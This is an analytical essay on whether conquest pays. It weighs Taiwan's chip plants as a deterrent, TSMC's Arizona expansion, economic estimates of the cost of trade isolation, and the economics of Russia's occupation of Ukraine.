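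Under the proposal, Taiwan would announce that it would never let an enemy capture the plants, and might install a mechanism to destroy them automatically once an invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would prepare to evacuate the engineers and promise them refuge. Taiwan could also aim missiles at chip plants on the mainland, and the allies would plan an embargo on chips for China. McKinney and Harris wanted to combine these threats with guerrilla resistance, wider sanctions and the prospect that some of China's neighbours would acquire nuclear weapons, because they did not expect any single penalty to be enough.

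"Broken Nest", a 2021 paper by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposes that Taiwan threaten to destroy its chip plants if China invades. It calls this deterrence by punishment, because destroying the plants would cut China off from its most important chip supplier. In 2020 Chinese companies made only 6 percent of the chips used in China. The threat would also be deterrence by denial, because China could not capture the plants intact.

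The main weakness of threatening to destroy the plants is credibility. If Taiwan were losing the war, its leaders would have to destroy the industry on which the population's future income depended, and the Chinese government would discount the threat if it expected them to hesitate. An automatic trigger would remove the hesitation but could go off by mistake. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's own missiles need advanced chips, so the plan would weaken Taiwan's defence during the war. Critics of the plan prefer an embargo, which would leave the plants standing.

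Evacuating the engineers before China could close off the island would reduce Taiwan's chip production and might convince everyone else that Taiwan expected to lose.

McKinney and Harris cite Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany did not invade, but Sweden also sold it iron ore for most of the war, so Germany had a supply to lose. The precedent supports such a threat only where the attacker can buy what it wants without invading.

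### Reasons to invade anyway

China's main motives for wanting Taiwan are not economic. The Communist government has claimed the island since 1949, and it shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC opened in 1987. The analyst Mike Sweeney, quoted by the think tank Defense Priorities, called a war over Taiwan "a fight over the core conception of modern China's soul". If he is right, China would want Taiwan almost as much without the chip plants.

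McKinney and Harris reply that Chinese leaders also care about growth, stability and prestige, and have long tolerated Taiwan's separation. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he would not take the island back if the Americans offered it, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. Their strategy would make Taiwan "unwantable" again. They also wanted the United States to reassure China that waiting would not mean losing Taiwan for good. This is a good answer to the claim that losses never matter to China, but their argument relies on China's fear of an economic crisis at home. The war itself would cause that crisis, and the small value of the captured plants would add little to China's losses.

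Stopping the plants could also raise China's power relative to its rivals, which was Brooks's test. Suppose, as an invented example, that rival countries get 70 advanced chips a year from Taiwan and 30 from elsewhere, while China makes 10 and can buy 20 from Taiwan. Without the plants, the rivals would have 30 and China 10, so China's supply would rise from 30% of its rivals' supply to about 33%.

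| Situation | China's supply | Rivals' supply | China's supply as a share of its rivals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| China buys from Taiwan | 30 | 100 | 30 percent |
| Export controls stop China buying from Taiwan | 10 | 100 | 10 percent |
| War stops the plants in Taiwan | 10 | 30 | 33 percent |
| War stops them after rivals have added 30 elsewhere | 10 | 60 | 17 percent |

If China can buy from Taiwan, it loses two thirds of its chip supply in a war and barely improves its position relative to its rivals. If export controls have already cut it off, war more than triples its relative position without reducing its supply. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Chinese firms can still buy many other chips from TSMC, so the real situation is between the first two rows.

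Tighter export controls slow China's progress in peacetime, but they also reduce what it would lose by attacking Taiwan. So does an embargo that China expects whether or not it attacks. This effect is probably small next to the other losses China would suffer in a war, and its rivals' advantage would shrink slowly because the chips they have already installed would keep working for years.

### TSMC in Arizona

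Since 2020, TSMC has been trying to reproduce its Taiwanese plants in Arizona. The conditions for moving tacit knowledge are favourable, because TSMC wants the transfer to succeed and its suppliers and customers support it.

TSMC planned to start production at its first plant in Arizona in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because too few workers had experience installing such specialised equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. It had already taken hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training that lasted a year or more. In 2024 about half of its roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

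The plant then recovered most of the lost time. Commercial production began in the last quarter of 2024, according to UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій*, with a 4-nanometre process that TSMC had introduced in Taiwan about two years earlier. In October 2024 the head of its American business reportedly said that early yields were about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC has not published yields that outsiders could check, but the plant earned a profit of about NT$54 billion ($1.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026.

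TSMC's American operation is still small. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue passed NT$40 billion, out of about NT$1.2 trillion for the whole company, and some of its AI chips had to go back to Taiwan for packaging (何, 2026, *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*). TSMC has finished building a second plant, which is due to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule (聯合新聞網, *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*). Reports disagree on whether it will make 3-nanometre or 2-nanometre chips. Machines should start arriving at a third plant in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). In July 2026 the company raised its planned investment in the United States to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*).

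TSMC's experience in Arizona is good evidence that chipmaking skill can leave Taiwan when enough experienced people go with it. Engineers who escaped an invasion could therefore rebuild some of the industry abroad, though it would take years. After a conquest, a few hundred TSMC engineers who stayed and cooperated might also be able to teach China's own chipmakers. Those chipmakers would still lack ASML's machines and service, which TSMC has had in Arizona from the start.

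Recruiting local people has been harder. Philip Wong, a Stanford professor and former chief scientist at TSMC, found that only 17 percent of his former doctoral students worked for companies that make chips, according to The Business Times' *Why Trump’s tech dreams are quietly crumbling*. The rest had the skills but chose other work, mostly at firms that design or use chips.

### Does moving plants abroad weaken the shield?

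Many people in Taiwan worry that the United States will care less about the island once Americans can make their own advanced chips. The American government is pressing for this domestic production. Taiwan agreed earlier in 2026 to invest more in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and the US commerce secretary has since said that tariffs are coming for chip companies that do not manufacture there (The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026)).

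The worry looks premature. David Feith, a former US National Security Council official, said in June that Taiwan's role in supplying AI would be irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). TSMC has 13 projects under way in Taiwan and five or six abroad, and TrendForce forecasts that Taiwan will have more than half of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity in 2030.

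Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears instead that the Arizona investment may come to look like a large bribe that gives Washington a stake in protecting Taiwan. He argues that the United States should not fight China over Taiwan's chip plants. The investment could either weaken or strengthen the American stake in Taiwan, because American firms will depend less on Taiwan's factories but more on a Taiwanese company.

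The last row of the table suggests that China gains less by stopping production in Taiwan if rivals can make more chips elsewhere, a further benefit that this debate usually leaves out. Moving plants abroad may therefore weaken both other countries' reason to defend the island and one of China's reasons to attack it. The net effect depends mostly on whether China expects American forces to fight, and chips are only one of the American interests involved.

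Young raised the extreme possibility that if China invaded, the United States might destroy TSMC's plants in Taiwan so that advanced production remained only on American soil. TSMC's Arizona plants would reduce the harm to the United States from doing so, and Taiwan might have no say in the decision.

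## The cost to a conqueror of losing access to world production

If other countries stop trading with a conqueror, its own industry loses parts, customers and technology. In the earlier example, the conqueror's gain of 55 a year from the richest territory would be canceled if its home output fell by 2.75 percent. Economists have a standard way of estimating such losses, and the estimates can be checked against a few economies that suddenly closed or opened their borders.

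### A formula for the loss

Economists call an economy that does not trade with the outside world an autarky. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a large family of trade models, two numbers are enough to calculate what a country would lose by becoming one:

Loss = 1 − s^(1/e)

Here s is the share of the country's spending that goes to domestic goods, and e is the trade elasticity, the percentage by which imports fall relative to purchases of domestic goods when the cost of trading rises by 1 percent. The loss is larger if the country buys many foreign goods (a low s) and smaller if buyers switch easily between foreign and domestic goods (a high e). With s = 0.8 and e = 4, the loss is 5.4 percent of real income every year. For the United States in 2000, where imports were only 7 percent of spending, Arkolakis and his co-authors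 calculated a loss of between 0.7 and 1.4 percent.

These numbers are small partly because the simple formula treats all goods as finished products. In a global value chain, many imports are parts, and losing them makes domestic goods more expensive too. Suppose inputs bought from other firms make up half the cost of every product. If losing imports raises prices by 1 percent, input costs also rise by 1 percent, which adds half a percent to prices. That raises input costs again, adding a quarter of a percent, and so on. The total approaches 2 percent, so the exponent doubles from 1/e to 2/e, and the loss in the example rises from 5.4 to 10.6 percent.

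| Share of spending on home goods (s) | Trade elasticity (e) | Loss, finished goods only | Loss if half of cost is traded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 2.6 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5.4 percent | 10.6 percent |
| 0.6 | 4 | 12.0 percent | 22.5 percent |
| 0.8 | 1 | 20.0 percent | 36.0 percent |

*Trade Theory with Numbers* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2013) applies several versions of the formula to 2008 data for 40 countries. With one kind of good and no traded inputs, the average loss from isolation is 4.4 percent. It rises to 15.3 percent when the economy is divided into 35 sectors, and to about 27 percent when traded inputs are added. Large countries lose much less than small ones because they make more of what they use. The simple version gives 1.8 percent for the United States and 8.1 percent for Hungary, and traded inputs raise the American figure only to about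 8 percent. The states most able to conquer a rich neighbour are therefore mostly those that would lose least from isolation.

The larger averages need some caution because the many-sector version of the formula assumes that people spend a fixed share of their income on each kind of good, whatever it costs. If a country cannot make one of the goods at all, the calculated loss is infinite, although in practice people would do without it or use something else. The formula also compares two settled economies, one with trade and one without, and leaves out the disruption in between, which may matter most to a government planning a war.

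### Economies that closed or opened suddenly

Complete isolation from trade is rare, so economists have had to study unusual cases. In December 1807 the United States stopped its own ships from sailing to foreign ports. President Thomas Jefferson wanted to protect them from the British and French navies and to force Britain to respect American shipping. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million in 1807 to $9 million in 1808. At home, prices fell by about 27 percent for the main export crops and rose by about a third for imported goods.

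Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used these prices to estimate the loss. At embargo prices, the imports Americans bought in 1807 would have cost $113 million, while the goods and shipping services they sold abroad would have been worth only $66 million. The $47 million difference is a first estimate of the loss. Irwin then subtracted about $9 million, mostly customs revenue from ships still arriving, and about $5 million because Americans could make or use more of the goods that had become relatively cheap. This left $33 million, or about 5 percent of national income, with a plausible range of 4.2 to 5.5 percent. Exports and shipping had been about 13 percent of national income.

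The embargo also shows what can happen to the side that stops trading. Britain did not change its policy. New England merchants protested and began to defy the law, and there was talk of secession. The House of Representatives had passed the embargo by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 it voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. Congress repealed it in March, after 14 months. Countries that cut off a conqueror would also bear losses, and their voters may tire of them before the conqueror gives way.

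Japan, by contrast, gained access to trade in 1859, when Western powers forced it to open after more than two centuries of near isolation. Bernhofen and Brown used the opening as a natural experiment in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (2005). They estimated that Japan in 1851–53 would have needed extra income equal to at most 8 to 9 percent of its output to afford what it could have consumed by trading. This estimate covers only the gain from exchanging goods, not whatever Japan later gained by learning foreign technology.

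Neither country depended on imported parts as a modern economy does. The Gaza Strip in 2007 is a closer case, though it was much poorer than the countries Brooks had in mind. Israel and Egypt blockaded it from September 2007, after the Islamist movement Hamas took control. Exports almost stopped, and imports other than energy fell by about three quarters. In *When trade stops*, Etkes and Zimring (2014) compared households there with households in the West Bank, which was not blockaded but had similar institutions and similar trends in prices and spending.

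By 2009 the average household in Gaza had suffered a loss equivalent to 14 to 27 percent of its spending before the blockade, and richer households lost proportionally more. Value added per worker fell by 20 percent overall and by 36 percent in manufacturing, but by less than 1 percent in services. Manufacturing lost a third of its jobs. Workers left the industries that relied most on imported inputs or foreign customers, much as Brooks would have predicted for a conquered territory.

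The simple formula predicts a loss of at most 10.1 percent for Gaza, so the measured loss was between one and a half and almost three times as large. Etkes and Zimring point out that the blockade lasted less than three years, too short for the economy to adjust fully, but Gaza also still had its imported machines, which would eventually have worn out. A three-week war at the turn of 2009 hardly affected prices, and output recovered quickly. A harder problem is that Gaza and the West Bank had rival governments from 2007, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of Hamas's rule from those of the blockade. Still, Gaza is the best evidence that the first years of isolation can cost much more than the standard formula implies.

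### A few goods matter most

Etkes and Zimring also tried a formula by the economist Ralph Ossa, which gave a loss of up to 24.3 percent, close to the upper end of what they measured. Ossa argued, most fully in a 2015 article, that an average trade elasticity hides the goods that buyers cannot replace. Losing a chemical that every chip plant needs may stop a whole industry, while losing foreign clothes is an inconvenience.

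Using an average elasticity can greatly understate the loss from being cut off from trade, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country spends 90 percent of its income on ordinary goods with an elasticity of 8 and 10 percent on critical goods with an elasticity of 0.5, and makes 80 percent of what it buys of each kind. The average elasticity is 7.25, so the simple formula gives a loss of 3 percent. Applying the formula to each kind of good separately and combining the results gives 6.7 percent. If the country makes only 20 percent of its critical goods, and enough of the ordinary ones to keep the average at 80 percent, the loss is 29 percent.

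A conqueror can therefore look almost self-sufficient in trade statistics and still be very vulnerable. It can also be less vulnerable than its dependence on a critical good suggests, because such a good is usually a small part of total trade and may be easy to hoard or smuggle.

### A world in two blocs

A major war of conquest by a large country is more likely to make some countries stop trading with it than to make all of them stop. Economists have modelled this as a split of the world economy into blocs. Staff of the International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2023 that trade barriers could eventually cost 0.2 percent of world output if the split was limited and almost 7 percent if it was severe. In some countries the loss could reach 8 to 12 percent if technology also stopped flowing between the blocs. In April 2025 the head of the World Trade Organization, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala,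 put the long-run loss from a split into two blocs at nearly 7 percent of world output.

These estimates are for the whole world, and an aggressor's own loss would depend on which countries joined its side. A country that kept half of its trading partners would probably lose less than the formula for complete isolation implies, especially if the other half sold to it through middlemen. The models also assume that the blocs are permanent and that firms have years to adjust, so they estimate the lasting loss better than the initial crisis.

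### Germany without Russian gas

After Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, the German government had to decide whether to stop buying Russian natural gas, which made up more than half of the country's supply. In March, economists including Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and Moritz Schularick estimated that a sudden stop to Russian energy imports would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 percent. Industry leaders expected a far larger loss, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such models.

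The disagreement was about how easily firms and households could replace gas. The table below uses a standard production model in which gas accounts for 1 percent of all costs and its supply falls by 30 percent. The elasticity of substitution measures how much firms reduce their use of an input, relative to other inputs, when its relative price rises. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of gas reduces its relative use by about 1 percent.

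| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 0 (no replacement possible) | 30 percent |
| 0.05 | 11 percent |
| 0.1 | 2.3 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.4 percent |

The industry leaders were in effect arguing for the first row, and the economists' worst case was close to the third. At the bottom of the range, even a little flexibility avoids most of the damage, because a few users who can switch fuels or import a finished product free up gas for those who cannot.

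Germany was still buying Russian gas when Russia cut deliveries from June and ended them through the main pipeline at the end of August. German gas use fell by about a fifth from earlier years. National output dipped during the winter and fell by less than 1 percent in 2023. Fertilizer and chemical producers cut production sharply and bought some of their raw materials abroad. Two years later, production in energy-intensive industries was still well below its old level.

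The forecast held up well, though conditions were easier than the economists had modelled. The gas stopped in late summer instead of April, so Germany had time to fill its storage, and the winter was mild. The government promised up to 200 billion euros to hold down energy bills, and the country paid far more for its imports, which output figures do not fully capture. Above all, Germany could still buy from everyone else. It took more gas from Norway and the Netherlands and opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022, after less than a year of construction. A conqueror that lost many suppliers at once could not adapt as easily, but it would probably still do better than its factory managers predicted.

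### Trade between enemies

The political scientist Mariya Grinberg showed in a 2021 article and a later book, *Trade in War*, that governments at war regularly allow some trade with the enemy, deciding product by product what to permit. Supporters of the restraint argument, by contrast, usually assume that war ends trade, at least between the countries that are fighting.

One explanation for wartime trade between enemies is that a government is willing to sell something if the enemy will need longer to turn it into military strength than the war is likely to last. The same explanation holds that a government also keeps trading when stopping would do lasting damage to its own economy. Britain, for example, restricted more of its trade with Germany during the First World War as it came to expect a longer fight. During the Crimean War in the 1850s, Russian hemp, flax and tallow still reached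 Britain through Prussia. Ukraine carried Russian gas through its pipelines to European buyers, for a fee, until the contract ran out at the end of 2024, nearly three years into the full-scale invasion.

Neutral countries have even less reason to stop trading than enemies do. If Grinberg is right, an aggressor that everyone expects to win quickly should lose less trade than one expected to fight for years. Aggressors tend to expect quick victories, so they may expect to keep much of their trade. This weakens the deterrent when they decide whether to attack, even if the war turns out to be long and the trade stops.

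### How much the restraint weighs

The evidence suggests that a large economy with time to adjust would lose between 2 and 8 percent of its yearly income if completely isolated, and less if partly isolated. A small economy could lose a quarter of its income. The first years may be much worse for either if critical inputs run out.

At the low end of that range, the 55 a year from the territory in the earlier example would still cover the loss at home, but at the high end it would not. Losing 8 percent of a home output of 2,000 would cost the conqueror 160 a year, almost three times what the territory yields. But losses shrink as firms adapt. Suppose the loss is 160 in the first year, 80 in the second and 40 a year from then on. After counting the territory's yield, the conqueror is 130 behind after two years, gains 15 a year after that, and comes out ahead in the eleventh year. Whether a government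 would accept that delay may depend on how far ahead it plans and whether it faces unrest at home soon.

A government that expects isolation can also prepare for it. In the simple formula, a country that raises its home share of spending from 0.8 to 0.9 in peacetime gives up 2.9 percent of its income every year, and a complete cut-off would then cost it 2.6 percent instead of 5.4. The total loss is the same, but the country already bears about half of it before invading, so the threat of being cut off deters it less.

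Stockpiling is a relatively cheap way for a conqueror to prepare for losing access to imports. If a country spends 1 percent of its annual output on an input, a two-year supply costs about 2 percent of one year's output, plus storage, and gives engineers two years to find a substitute. Nazi Germany, whose leaders remembered the British blockade of the First World War, spent heavily on synthetic fuel and rubber from 1936. Since 2020, China has followed a policy called "dual circulation", which aims to reduce its dependence on foreign technology and markets while keeping other countries dependent on Chinese supplies. The policy may be an ordinary response to American export controls and does not prove that China intends to attack anyone, but it lowers the economic cost of an attack.

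Other countries can also weaken the deterrent by cutting off trade too early. In the summer of 1941, the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off Japan's oil, most of which had come from America, in response to its advance into French Indochina. Japan had reserves for about two years at most. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked in December. They understood the consequences of losing access to world production, but they had already lost it and saw conquest as the way to get it back.

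## Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a test

Japan had already lost its access to world trade when it attacked in 1941, but Russia still had that access when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia sold gas to Germany, kept much of its central bank's money in Europe, and relied on Airbus and Boeing planes to carry its passengers. If the fear of losing trade restrains conquerors, it should have given Russia's leaders some reason not to invade.

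The argument that knowledge economies are hard to plunder applied much less to Ukraine. Brooks limited it to the most advanced economies, and Ukraine produced less than $5,000 per person in 2021, about a tenth of the German figure. Food and metals made up about two thirds of its goods exports. Ukraine had programmers, nuclear engineers and aircraft designers, but it also had farmland, coal, steel and minerals, which Brooks and Van Evera thought an occupier could still exploit. The war is therefore a poor test of that argument, though it is a fair test of whether a state will risk its trade for territory.

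### What Russia holds

Nearly five years later, Russia controls about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea, which it annexed in 2014, according to LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* Talks in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 led to a prisoner exchange but no ceasefire. Ukraine has offered to stop fighting along the present front line, while Russia demands the rest of Donbas, the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk (The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*). Cole (2026) reported in *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* that the front moved little between May and November, and that Russia lost more ground than it took in September and October. Russia's long-range strikes continue, and the Kremlin has publicly accepted that they may endanger foreign embassies, according to Noonan's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 2,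 2026* (2026).

Liberman argued in *The Spoils of Conquest* (1993) that conquest can be profitable. But *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine* (2025), which he wrote with Kosenko for Foreign Affairs, concluded that Russia would gain very little. It is one of the fullest accounts of what the territory is worth. The table combines its estimates with those for the Azovstal steelworks from The Moscow Times' *Systemic Degradation* (2026) and for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant from Fakti.bg's *IAEA negotiates local ceasefire for repair of Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant*.

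| | Before | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| People in the five occupied regions | 11.4 million (before 2014) | 5 million at most |
| Yearly output of the Russian-held part of Donetsk region | more than $15 billion (last year under Ukraine) | about $3 billion (2024) |
| Coal from Donetsk region | 37.8 million tons (2013, whole region) | 2.9 million tons (2022, occupied part) |
| Jobs at Azovstal | 11,000 | none |
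| Electricity from the Zaporizhzhia plant | about a fifth of Ukraine's supply | none since September 2022 |

Kosenko and Liberman relied partly on reports by the occupation authorities and called their output figures upper bounds. But the coal figures exaggerate the fall, because the earlier figure includes mines that Russia did not hold in 2022. Even so, occupied Donetsk, which was never rich, has lost more than 80 percent of its output. In the earlier worked example, a loss of about that size made a rich economy no more valuable to a conqueror than farmland.

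Crimea is a useful comparison because Russia took it in 2014 almost without fighting. Its population has fallen by 17 percent and its economy by roughly 16 percent, according to Kosenko and Liberman, although Russia spent more than $10 billion on construction subsidies there in the first five years. By 2018 it had about a tenth as many small and medium-sized firms as before. Sanctions kept most foreign companies away, and even large Russian banks were reluctant to open branches. The contrast with Donetsk suggests that battle and the flight of residents caused most of the damage in the east. A conqueror who wins quickly and meets little resistance may keep most of an ordinary economy, as Liberman argued in the 1990s.

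Destroyed buildings cannot fully explain the losses of firms under Russian occupation. In *Firm Performance under Military Occupation*, Onyshchenko, Tsapin and Yaremko (2026) compared the accounts of firms in postal areas that Russia occupied in 2022–23 with those of firms in areas it never held. Sales and employment dipped during short occupations and recovered after liberation, but fell heavily and stayed low where the occupation lasted. The firms' buildings and equipment changed in much the same way as those of firms elsewhere in Ukraine, so the economists attribute the losses mainly to weak local demand, broken supply links and uncertainty about the rules.

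Brooks predicted these kinds of loss, and they occurred in an economy less advanced than the ones he had in mind. But company accounts may miss damage that owners could not inspect. They also cover only the original firm, so if Russians took over a factory and ran it under another name, its sales would probably be missing, even though they would be a gain to the conqueror.

### The steelworks, the minerals and the power station

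Azovstal, in Mariupol, was one of the largest steelworks in Europe. Conquerors have often managed to use assets like this, as Germany did with the steelworks of Belgium and France, but Russian bombardment wrecked Azovstal while Ukrainian soldiers held out in the tunnels beneath it until May 2022. Even intact, the plant would have been cut off from its Ukrainian iron ore, but Russia has ore and coal of its own, so Russia's loss of the plant had little to do with global value chains.

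Russia's advance has also cut Ukraine's production without adding much to Russia's. The Polish research centre OSW reports that Ukraine's hard coal output fell by 31 percent in 2025, partly because Russia had occupied mines near Pokrovsk. By Brooks's test of relative power, a mine that neither side can work still counts slightly in Russia's favour.

In 2025 Ukraine's government valued the natural resources of the occupied regions at $350 billion, before the cost of extracting them. If a fifth of that, $70 billion, remained after all costs and arrived evenly over fifty years, it would provide $1.4 billion a year. That income would be worth about $14 billion today to a conqueror who discounts the future at 10 percent because it may lose the land. Kosenko and Liberman dismiss a much larger estimate, $11.9 trillion for coal alone, as grossly exaggerated. They add that the coal industry was already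 declining and that Ukraine still holds most of the lithium.

Farmland has been the easiest occupied asset for Russia to use. Russia exports grain from the occupied parts of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, where roads, railways and warehouses are mostly intact. Kosenko and Liberman estimate that this grain brings in less than 1 percent of Russia's agricultural export revenue, which means at most about $400 million a year. The breach of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 emptied the reservoir that irrigated much of the land.

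That reservoir also cooled the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe. Its six reactors could produce about 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth some $2 billion at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would make the plant one of the most valuable things Russia has captured. Russia has earned nothing from it. All six are in cold shutdown and need outside electricity to keep their fuel cool. In late November 2026 the plant lost its external supply and fell back on diesel generators for the 28th time in the war, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, was trying to arrange a ninth local truce so engineers could repair the power lines.

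The plant has also lost well over half of its staff. The head of the IAEA said that recent drone attacks on the workers and the towns where they live had killed one employee, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported. Several of the reactors had used fuel from the American company Westinghouse, which Russian operators would have to replace. Russia builds and runs reactors of the same type, so it could probably staff and fuel the plant if the fighting stopped. The front line has protected Ukraine's claim to this income better than the workers' skills have. The plant has some value in negotiations, and an American peace proposal in November 2025 would have divided its electricity equally between the two countries.

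### Who pays for the occupied regions

Russia has sent money to the occupied Ukrainian regions, whereas a profitable conquest would bring money into its treasury. Federal subsidies made up more than 90 percent of the budgets of Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson in 2023 and were due to reach 483 billion roubles, about €4.9 billion, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Federal secrets* (2023). If Russia took 30 percent of the four regions' output, that output would have to exceed €16 billion a year to cover the subsidies. Donetsk, the most populous of the four, produces about $3 billion.

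The four regions' dependence on Moscow may be falling. Forbes expected subsidies to drop to 60 to 75 percent of their budgets in 2024, and reported that the Donetsk region had doubled its own revenue in 2023 to 51 billion roubles, according to The Moscow Times (2024). But all four were due to receive record grants in 2026, from 14 billion roubles for Kherson to 78 billion for Donetsk. These grants look much smaller than the 2023 total, probably because they cover only one kind of transfer. A Russian deputy prime minister said in October 2025 that the regions' budgets would reach the Russian average balance by 2036, according to the Kherson news site Most.

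An occupation can lose money every year without forcing the occupier to leave. Russia can afford to subsidize the Ukrainian regions it occupies. The subsidies came to about 1.5 percent of federal spending in 2023, and Tatiana Mikhailova, an economist at Penn State University, told The Moscow Times that the regions have too few people to break the budget.

Some of the spending pays for things other than holding the territory. The Kremlin reportedly set aside $11.8 billion for the regions' development in 2024–26, three times the combined sum for 20 regions of Russia, and directed much of it to transport and mining, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Rebuilding Occupied Ukraine for Extraction*. Between 2022 and 2025 Russia built, repaired or upgraded more than 2,500 kilometres of railways and roads in the occupied regions and nearby, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in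 Kyiv Post's *Putin Builds ‘New Russia’ in Occupied Ukraine, Tightening Grip on Seized Land*. The railways carry troops as well as coal and grain, so part of what Russia spent on them is a cost of the war.

Ordinary industry gets much less help. At a metalworking plant in Melitopol in January 2026, workers who had not been paid for two months huddled around a fire under a roof full of holes. Yet the Russia Program's *Economic crime and illicit finance in Russia’s occupation regime in Ukraine* describes how the occupation channels new income to Russian oligarchs, who then have an interest in continuing it. A conquest that costs the state money can still enrich people whose support the ruler needs.

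Conquering more of Ukraine would also have meant a larger repair bill. The latest joint assessment by the World Bank, the United Nations, the European Union and Ukraine's government estimates damage up to the end of 2025 at $195.1 billion and wider economic losses at $666.7 billion (United Nations in Ukraine's *World Bank, United Nations and the European Union issues Rapid Damage*). Rebuilding would cost almost $588 billion (more than €500 billion) over ten years, according to UNDP's *Updated Ukraine Recovery and Reconstruction Needs Assessment Released* (2026). That is more than Russia's entire federal budget for 2026, about €455 billion at the exchange rate of the time. A conqueror is not obliged to repair what it takes, but destroyed property generates no tax revenue.

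### What Russia lost at home

Within days of the invasion, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half of the total. They banned the sale of many components and machines to Russia, and hundreds of foreign companies left Russia or sold their businesses there. In the spring of 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 percent that year, and the World Bank expected 11.2 percent.

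By official figures, Russia's economy shrank by 1 to 2 percent in 2022, then grew by more than 4 percent in both 2023 and 2024 and by about 1 percent in 2025. Output in 2025 was 8 or 9 percent higher than in 2021, about what steady growth of 2 percent a year would have produced. Oil prices rose in 2022, and China, India and Turkey bought much of the oil that Europe no longer wanted. The Atlantic Council credits China in particular with rescuing Russia.

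The car and aircraft industries, which depended most on foreign partners, did far worse than average. Russian factories made about 450,000 passenger cars in 2022, two thirds fewer than the year before, and Chinese brands later took more than half of the market. Russian airlines kept more than 400 aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies, but could no longer buy parts from Airbus or Boeing and had to get them through intermediaries or from grounded aircraft. The government planned to replace the Western fleet with Russian airliners. But the two main models, the Superjet and the MC-21, had relied on Western engines and hundreds of other foreign parts, and manufacturers had delivered only a handful of new airliners by the end of 2025. Brooks expected roughly this outcome for an industry cut off from the rest of its production chain, but here the industries belonged to the invader.

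In other areas, smuggling and rerouted trade reduced the effect of sanctions. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods useful for making weapons were only about 10 percent lower in 2023 than before the export controls. But researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of restricted goods that China sold to Russia rose 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for the same goods sold to other countries.

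The growth figures may not show how well Russians are doing, for two reasons. Shells and tanks count as output, although consumers can't use them and the army soon uses them up. The figures also depend on the measure of inflation. If the value of output in roubles rises by 15 percent and prices rise by 10 percent, real growth is 4.5 percent, but if prices really rose by 13 percent, it is only 1.8 percent. Russia has stopped publishing many economic statistics, and outsiders cannot check the military ones. Undisclosed items make up 28.8 percent of planned federal spending for 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly 40% of Russian budget earmarked for military and police* (2025).

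The readily usable money in Russia's National Welfare Fund, its main savings, also shrank by two thirds over three years, to $37.5 billion by the end of 2024, according to Kosenko and Liberman. The federal deficit in 2025 was 5.64 trillion roubles, or about 2.6 percent of national output, five times the planned share (The Moscow Times, *Russia's Regions Post Largest Ever Budget Deficit in 2025*, 2026). In November 2026 the Israeli news site Ynet reported that the economy ministry had cut its growth forecast for the year to 0.4 percent, and that oil and gas revenue in the first quarter had been 45 percent lower than a year earlier. Ukrainian drones caused some of this trouble, as the latest wave of strikes had put about 30 percent of Russia's oil refining out of action.

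This fits earlier estimates of what a large economy loses when it is only partly cut off. The loss has grown over time, but it has not been large enough to stop the war.

### What Moscow expected

Russian leaders did not plan for a long war. Captured orders, which the British defence institute RUSI analysed in 2022, show that the army expected to overrun Ukraine in about ten days and be ready to annex it by August. The political scientist Dale Copeland wrote in *When Trade Leads to War* (Foreign Affairs, 2022) that Putin shared the common belief that Russia could beat Ukraine in a few weeks. The European Union depended on Russia for about 40 percent of its gas and had kept buying it after Russia annexed Crimea, so Putin had reason to think that Europe would protest and then carry on trading.

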